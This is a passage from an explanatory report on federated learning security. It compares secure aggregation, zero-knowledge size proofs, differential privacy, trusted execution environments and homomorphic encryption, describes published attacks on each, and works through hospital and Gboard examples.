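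These three are not typical, because Google, the drug companies and a well-known medical consortium have specialists and a reputation to protect. A few clinics that install Flower from a tutorial are less likely to publish a paper about their security, and probably less likely to have strong security.

### No confirmed attack, and why that proves little

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a production federation or reconstructing participants' records from its updates. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no known exploitation of the two more serious FLARE flaws of 2026. But it made those entries on 29 April, one day after NVIDIA published the flaws, so there had been little time to notice an attack.

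Many attacks would leave no evidence to report. An honest-but-curious server reconstructs records from updates on its own computer, where no participant can see it. Backdoors and small losses of accuracy are also easy to miss, and an operator who does notice a loss may blame poor data and retrain the model.

Public reports of a break-in may not mention the federation. If criminals steal a clinic's records and also use its credentials to send false model updates, the public will probably hear about the stolen records but perhaps not about the false updates. Privacy laws often require organisations to report leaks of personal data, but a company that finds a strange update in its logs usually has little reason to announce it.

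The effect of under-reporting is easy to calculate. Suppose that federations have run for a combined 300 years without a reported attack, and that attacks happen independently at a constant rate. If every attack becomes public, a rate above 1% per federation per year is unlikely, because it would have produced at least one report with a probability of 95%. If only one attack in twenty becomes public, the same silence is compatible with rates of up to 20%:

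highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / (years observed × share reported)

Nobody seems to know either number. The 300 years are invented. The share of attacks that become public could be far below one in twenty for those that only read data.

The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against frequent, crude sabotage than against attacks that are harder to notice. If attackers had repeatedly corrupted the model behind a popular phone keyboard, millions of people would have noticed strange suggestions, and journalists would probably have investigated. The same failure in a hospital federation with a few dozen users could go unnoticed by outsiders.

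## Protections tested, and whom each still has to trust

In the basic protocol, participants have to trust the server with their updates, and everyone has to trust everyone else to train honestly. Each protection in this section removes the need for some of that trust but relies on its own assumptions, such as a limit on how many participants collude.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Most later versions build on the protocol that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out when the server adds up the updates.

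In the earlier example, the three hospitals contribute +0.0036, +0.0090 and +0.0180 to one weight of the shared model. The protocol needs whole numbers, so they multiply these by 10,000 to get 36, 90 and 180. They add 1,000 to any negative result, then keep only the last three digits of every result. Suppose the clinic and the town hospital draw the mask 500, the clinic and the university hospital draw 120, and the town and university hospitals draw 700.

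| Hospital | Contribution | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 36 | + 500 + 120 | 656 |
| Town hospital | 90 | − 500 + 700 | 290 |
| University hospital | 180 | − 120 − 700 | 360 |
| Sum (last three digits) | 306 | 0 | 306 |

The server divides 306 by 10,000 and gets +0.0306, the same as without masks. It learns nothing from the clinic's 656, because a random mask makes every number from 0 to 999 equally likely.

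If the town hospital loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the masks no longer cancel. Participants therefore split their mask keys into shares beforehand, so that any t of them can rebuild a missing participant's masks. But a server could falsely report that the clinic had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask the clinic's update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by adding a second, private mask to each update. For any participant, the others will help remove either the pairwise masks or the private one, but never both.

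The guarantee depends on how many participants collude with the server. If the town and university hospitals both collude, the server can subtract their 90 and 180 from 306 to get the clinic's 36. No protocol that reveals the exact sum can prevent this. In a larger federation, the threshold t can weaken the guarantee further. If 20 hospitals set t at 11, then 11 colluding hospitals hold enough shares to remove both kinds of mask and expose each of the other nine hospitals' values separately.

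A server can also invent participants. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) lists these fake participants, known as Sybils, among the weaknesses of this approach. Bonawitz and colleagues defend against them with a directory where each participant registers a key that the others can check. Hospitals can easily check who is in the directory, but for phones it helps little if the company that runs the server can also register phones that don't exist.

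The protocol at most roughly doubles communication. With 1,024 participants and about a million numbers in each update, Bonawitz and colleagues calculated 1.73 times as much traffic as without masks. Computation grows faster, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding missing masks as a major bottleneck in large federations. A later version, SecAgg+, lets each participant exchange masks with only a few randomly chosen neighbours. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the server's total workload then grows in proportion to N log N instead of N², where N is the number of participants. But each participant now depends on those few neighbours, and if they all collude with the server, it can unmask that participant's update.

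### What the sum still gives away

Secure aggregation does not protect against a participant who reads the shared model. The university hospital can still subtract its own 180 from 306 to get the combined contribution of the clinic and the town hospital. The attack that recovered other participants' texts used only the average, so masks would not have affected it.

*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) points out that the formal guarantee covers everything except the sum, so it does not limit how much the sum reveals about one participant. The sum sometimes reveals a great deal, such as the record of a patient whose data alone activates a certain neuron. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a variant of the protocol to counter the reconstruction of data from sums.

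A server can also compare sums from different rounds. Suppose that only two of the three hospitals take part in each round, and that their contributions stay about the same:

- Clinic and town hospital: 126
- Clinic and university hospital: 216
- Town and university hospitals: 270

Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 72, which is twice the clinic's contribution. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) showed that a server can reconstruct individual updates in this way. It uses records of how often each participant took part to work out who was in each round. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) estimates only selected features of each participant's update, and reports that this makes membership inference more accurate than trying to rebuild the whole update. Both methods need participants who return, so they threaten hospitals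 more than phones that take part once.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different participants. For example, it could send everyone except the clinic a model whose neurons never activate. Their gradients would then be zero, so the sum would be the clinic's update. The attacks work with any number of participants, even if the protocol is flawless, which is why Pasquini and colleagues say that secure aggregation offered a "false sense of security". Participants could prevent this particular attack by checking that they all received the same model before they reply.

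### Screening updates that the server can't see

Masks also hide poisoned updates. To apply the median, the server needs the individual values 36, 90 and 180, but it has only the masked values 656, 290 and 360, whose median is meaningless. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues concluded in 2020 that secure aggregation disables every defence that examines individual updates. Participants could in principle compute a median jointly under encryption, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues wrote in *RoFL* (2021) that this would take too many computing resources to be practical.

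Blanco-Justicia and colleagues suggest hiding who sent an update instead of what it contains. Participants would pass each update among themselves before one of them delivered it to the server, which could then screen it without knowing its origin. They limit the idea to data that doesn't itself identify anyone. It suits three hospitals badly, since an update computed from 20 patients probably looks quite different from one computed from 2,000, which could reveal the sender.

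RoFL keeps the masks and adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each participant first sends a commitment, which fixes the update without disclosing it, and then proves that the committed update's length is within an agreed limit. This prevents an attacker from using the mask to hide an enormous update.

In Lycklama and colleagues' tests on images, a limit on the length of updates stopped every attempt to plant a backdoor with one enlarged update. It also worked against an attacker who took part in every round and targeted common images, such as by trying to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones. It was much less effective when the attacker targeted rare images, such as sevens written in the European style. Few honest participants have such images, so their updates do little to counteract the attacker's.

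Preparing a proof for an update with 262,000 numbers took a powerful computer 157 seconds and a weaker one 514 seconds. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each participant's proof. These times grow in proportion to the size of the update, so a model with 10 million weights would take the weaker computer more than five hours per round. Lycklama and colleagues offer several shortcuts. For instance, if the limit applies to each number separately, the server can check a random selection after the participants have committed to their updates. If 1% of the numbers in an update are too large, a check of 500 would miss all of them only 0.7% of the time.

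*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) makes a similar tradeoff. An oversized update has a small chance of passing, and that chance falls as the update gets larger.

Some of these systems, including RoFL, have to abandon the round if a participant cheats, so one attacker can stop training by cheating every time. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that removes the cheaters and finishes the round. It needs three exchanges between the server and the participants, while an earlier system with the same guarantee needs 9 to 13 with 1,000 participants. Each participant does about 1.6 times as much computing as in that system. The tested settings allow for at most 5% of participants to be corrupt, and the privacy proof assumes the server follows the protocol.

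A valid proof shows only that an update is within the size limit. In the example, the limit must be at least 180 for the university hospital to contribute honestly. The thief at the clinic can then send −180 instead of 36, which lowers the sum from 306 to 90. A common limit gives the smallest participant five times the influence its data justifies. The hospitals could set a separate limit for each member in proportion to its records, if they know the true record counts.

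### Differential privacy for a whole participant

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result itself, including the participants who receive it. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one individual's contributions. A randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

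P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The guarantee protects a whole participant only if "one individual's contributions" means everything that one phone or hospital contributes. The parameter ε limits how much more likely that participant's data can make any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for that limit to fail.

Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a phone's data was used. Ignoring δ, the attacker can never become more than 52% sure if ε is 0.1, or 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the limit rises to 99.3%, but there is still some protection, because an attacker who wrongly flags only 0.1% of the phones whose data wasn't used can identify at most 15% of those whose data was. These limits apply to the best possible attack, and real attacks usually do worse.

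To achieve this, the server (or a program acting for it) first clips each participant's update to a maximum length C, so that no participant can change the sum by more than C. It then adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of z × C, where z is the noise multiplier. A larger z gives a smaller ε. A participant's total privacy guarantee weakens with each round it joins.

Google trains its Gboard keyboard models with this kind of guarantee and expresses it in another unit, zCDP, which is easier to add up over many rounds. If ρ is the zCDP value, a standard conversion gives

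ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

Daly and colleagues compared an English model from Google's new system with the one then in production. ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which is equivalent to ε falling from 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model did as well as the old one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had argued that ε should be below 1, and that such strong protection was incompatible with reasonable accuracy in federated learning. They cited an experiment in which accuracy dropped significantly even with ε between 30 and 100. Google's results show that they were too pessimistic about a federation of millions, although an ε of 4.7 is still well above their limit.

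Much of Google's improvement came from better scheduling. The old system had to use whichever phones were available, so some took part up to eight times in 5,000 rounds. The new system collects the uploads first and then assigns them to rounds. 5,000 rounds of 6,500 places give 32.5 million places for 11.8 million uploads, so no phone has to take part more than three times. To reach a ρ of 0.232, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, while the new one needed only 5.16.

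### What the noise costs small federations and small participants

The same multiplier has very different effects in phone and hospital federations. If the server adds noise of 5.16 × C to the sum of 6,500 phones' updates, the noise in the average is about 0.0008 × C per weight. With three equally weighted hospitals, it would be 1.72 × C, so the noise on one weight would be larger than a hospital's entire clipped update. The hospitals would need still more noise because they take part in every round, rather than just three in 5,000.

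Small participants also lose more of their updates to clipping than large ones. In the hospital example, the clinic changes one weight by +0.40, the town hospital by +0.10 and the university hospital by +0.02. If this weight were the whole model and the server clipped updates at 0.10, the clinic would lose three quarters of its change and the others would lose nothing.

Weighting by records makes this worse. The university hospital can move the weighted average by up to 0.901 × C, so the noise must hide a change of that size. The clinic can move it by at most 0.009 × C, about a hundredth as much, so noise that hides the university hospital's participation is far too large for the clinic's contribution to matter.

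Hospitals may not need this guarantee, because their membership in a federation is often public and they have to protect each patient. They can instead clip and add noise for each record, although this again puts the clinic at the greatest disadvantage. A phone usually belongs to one person, so protecting the whole participant is the same as protecting that person.

### Who adds the noise

If the server adds the noise, the other participants and the model's users see only the noisy result, but the server sees every update and could skip the noise. If each device adds enough noise to protect itself, nobody has to trust the server, but the noise adds up across devices. With secure aggregation, each device can instead add only a small share of the noise.

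Suppose 10,000 phones take part and the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of s. If each phone adds independent noise, the standard deviation of the total noise grows with the square root of the number of phones.

| Who adds noise | Noise from each | Noise in the sum | Who could see an unprotected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | s, added once | s | The server |
| Each phone for itself | s | 100 × s | Nobody |
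| The phones jointly, with masks | s/100 | s | Nobody, if enough phones cooperate |

The joint method seems to combine the advantages of the other two. The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* rated it the best combination of accuracy and privacy when the server is honest-but-curious. Bell-Clark and colleagues add that it can match a trusted server's accuracy for sums but not for some harder calculations.

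The joint method also depends on the other participants. If 2,000 of the 10,000 phones leave out their noise, the total noise falls to 0.89 × s, which increases ρ by a quarter. Nobody would notice, because the masks hide each phone's noise, and a proof that an update is within bounds doesn't show that the update contains noise. A dishonest phone can also add its noise and then tell the server the value to subtract. Honest phones can compensate by each adding slightly more noise. With only three hospitals, if two collude with the server, the clinic is protected only by its own share of the noise, 0.58 × s, which triples ρ.

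### Hardware that proves what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts a program's memory so that even the computer's operator should be unable to read it. The processor can also prove to a remote device which program it is running, a process called remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The remote device then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.

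Eichner and colleagues proposed a system built on this in 2024, called confidential federated computations. Daly and colleagues describe how it works for Gboard:

1. A phone receives an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that the service's software appears in a public log.
2. The phone also looks in the log for the policy that governs its data. The policy contains the full text of the training program.
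3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE that runs exactly this program.
5. That TEE checks any other TEEs it needs, shares the work with them, and releases only results to which the program has added noise.

Outside experts can read the program and check that it adds the noise. In Google's old system, a phone's owner could, with great effort, examine the software on the phone but could not check the server. The new system also controls how the program restarts after a crash. If it last released a model in round 200 and fails in round 206, it may resume from round 200 or later, but not earlier. Resuming earlier would let the operator repeat a release with fresh noise each time and average the noise away.

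A TEE can also resolve the conflict between masks and robust aggregation, because the program inside it can examine each update and take the median while the operator sees only the result. Daly and colleagues report that Meta's Papaya system already combines phones' updates in TEEs on the server.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

Encryption doesn't hide everything a TEE does. Bell-Clark and colleagues, all at Google, found ways an insider could learn about users' data from the company's own system. In one, several TEEs count users by app and phone type and send one another their partial counts in encrypted messages. The insider adds fake Android users of every app and watches the length of the next message. In an early version of the software, that message was 190 bytes long if the target used Reddit on Android, but 217 bytes if the target used it on an iPhone, because the counts then needed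 a new entry.

Bell-Clark and colleagues fixed this by padding the messages by a random amount. They also designed a defence against an insider who watches how much memory the program uses. Message timing and memory access patterns remain open problems. These attacks concern counts rather than model training, whose messages may vary less in length.

TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025, is more serious. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic, as SecurityWeek reported. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two technologies Google's system runs on. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines. Weeks earlier, two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had defeated TEEs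 on machines with an older type of memory.

A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one computer, because its holder can run any program on unprotected hardware and sign a statement that it is the approved program. In a system like Google's, such a program might be able to obtain the decryption keys for users' uploads.

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* says trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to reduce how much people must trust remote servers they don't control. But AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for this attack on the memory bus, because SEV-SNP isn't supposed to prevent physical attacks. An outsider would have to get into a data centre to carry out the attack, but the company that owns the data centre already has access. Users therefore still have to trust that company not to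 tamper with its own machines, though this is much less than having to trust every engineer who can log in to the server.

Physical attacks matter most when the TEE belongs to a participant. OpenFL can run training inside TEEs on participants' machines, so that the server can check which program produced each update before using it. This should stop the thief at the clinic from sending an altered update. But with physical access to the computer and unlimited time, the thief might extract the attestation key and could then sign any update as the product of honest training. Even an intact TEE proves only that the right program ran, so the thief could still give it false patient records.

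### Stored data and the cost of combining protections

The clinic's own 20 records need a simpler protection. EDPS and AEPD recommend encrypting data stored on participants' devices. If the thief takes a computer that is switched off, disk encryption can protect the records, the saved models and the credentials for joining the federation. It does not help if the computer is running and unlocked, or if malware reads the files while the clinic is using them. It also can't hide the shared model from a dishonest participant, who has to decrypt it for training.

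EDPS and AEPD warn that no privacy technology is sufficient alone, and advise operators to keep using ordinary security measures. Zorz (2026), in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*, makes a similar point about vendors who promise encryption "in transit and at rest", because a cloud service usually has to decrypt the data to compute with it.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the server add up encrypted updates without being able to read them, as long as someone else holds the decryption key. Yüksel (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring*, tested it as part of a plan to protect heart recordings all the way from the sensor to the shared model. The plan uses TLS and ordinary encryption for transmission and storage, and homomorphic encryption for training across hospitals. The training data came from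 18,869 patients, whom Yüksel divided among simulated hospitals in four ways.

| How the data are divided | Accuracy | Extra computation for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| All in one place | 98.46% | – |
| Different patients at each site | 97.82% | 30% |
| Different measurements of the same patients | 99.91% | 456% |
| Patients divided, plus one site with recordings of everyone | 98.18% | 58% |
| Mixed, with one site also acting as the server | 97.09% | 1,200% |

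A task that takes an hour without encryption would take 78 minutes in the fastest arrangement and 13 hours in the slowest. Hospitals can't easily choose the fastest one, because the arrangement depends on who already holds which data.

A drop in accuracy from 98.46% to 97.82% means about 40% more errors, and a drop to 97.09% means almost twice as many, though Zorz writes that accuracy barely moved. Encryption is not necessarily the cause. The way the data was divided clearly matters too, since the model trained on different measurements of the same patients did better than the one trained on all the data in one place.

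Yüksel's experiments assume an honest-but-curious server and test the stages of the plan separately, so they don't show the overhead of running the whole chain in a working hospital. Zorz expects that overhead to be higher in real institutions, where data and networks are messier.

Combining protections doesn't always slow training. Google's new system uses TEEs and differential privacy, and trained its English keyboard model in three weeks, compared with two months for the previous system. It is faster because phones upload their data only once and the server no longer waits for them in every round. However, the largest models it had trained had only 10 million weights, and Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need graphics processors inside the TEEs.

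The table compares these protections with TLS and the median, and shows what each still depends on.

| Protection | Attack it limits | Party it no longer needs to trust | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Reading or altering messages on the way | The network, except to deliver messages | The server, and safe keys at both ends |
| Encryption of stored data | Theft of a device that is switched off | Whoever gets hold of the device | A safe key, and no malware while the device is in use |
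| Median | Poisoning by a minority | Any single participant | An honest majority, and a server that can see each update |
| Secure aggregation | Reading of single updates by the server | An honest-but-curious server | Enough participants who don't collude, and the same model for everyone |
| Secure aggregation with proofs of size | The same, plus enlarged updates | An honest-but-curious server, and participants who would enlarge their updates | A suitable limit, and a server that follows the protocol |
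| Homomorphic encryption of updates | Reading of single updates by the server | An honest-but-curious server | Whoever holds the decryption key |
| Noise added by the server | Inference from the shared model | Other participants and the model's users | The server, which sees every update |
| Noise added by each device for itself | Inference from its update or the shared model | The server and all other participants | The device's own software, and a task that tolerates much more noise |
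| Noise added jointly, with secure aggregation | Inference from the sum or the shared model | An honest-but-curious server | Enough participants who add their noise and keep it secret |
| TEE on the server | Reading of uploads, or secret changes to the program | Staff who can log in to the server | The chip's manufacturer, the owner of the building, and a sound program |
| TEE on a participant's machine | Altered updates | The participant's other software | The chip's manufacturer, an owner who doesn't tamper with the machine, and honest data |
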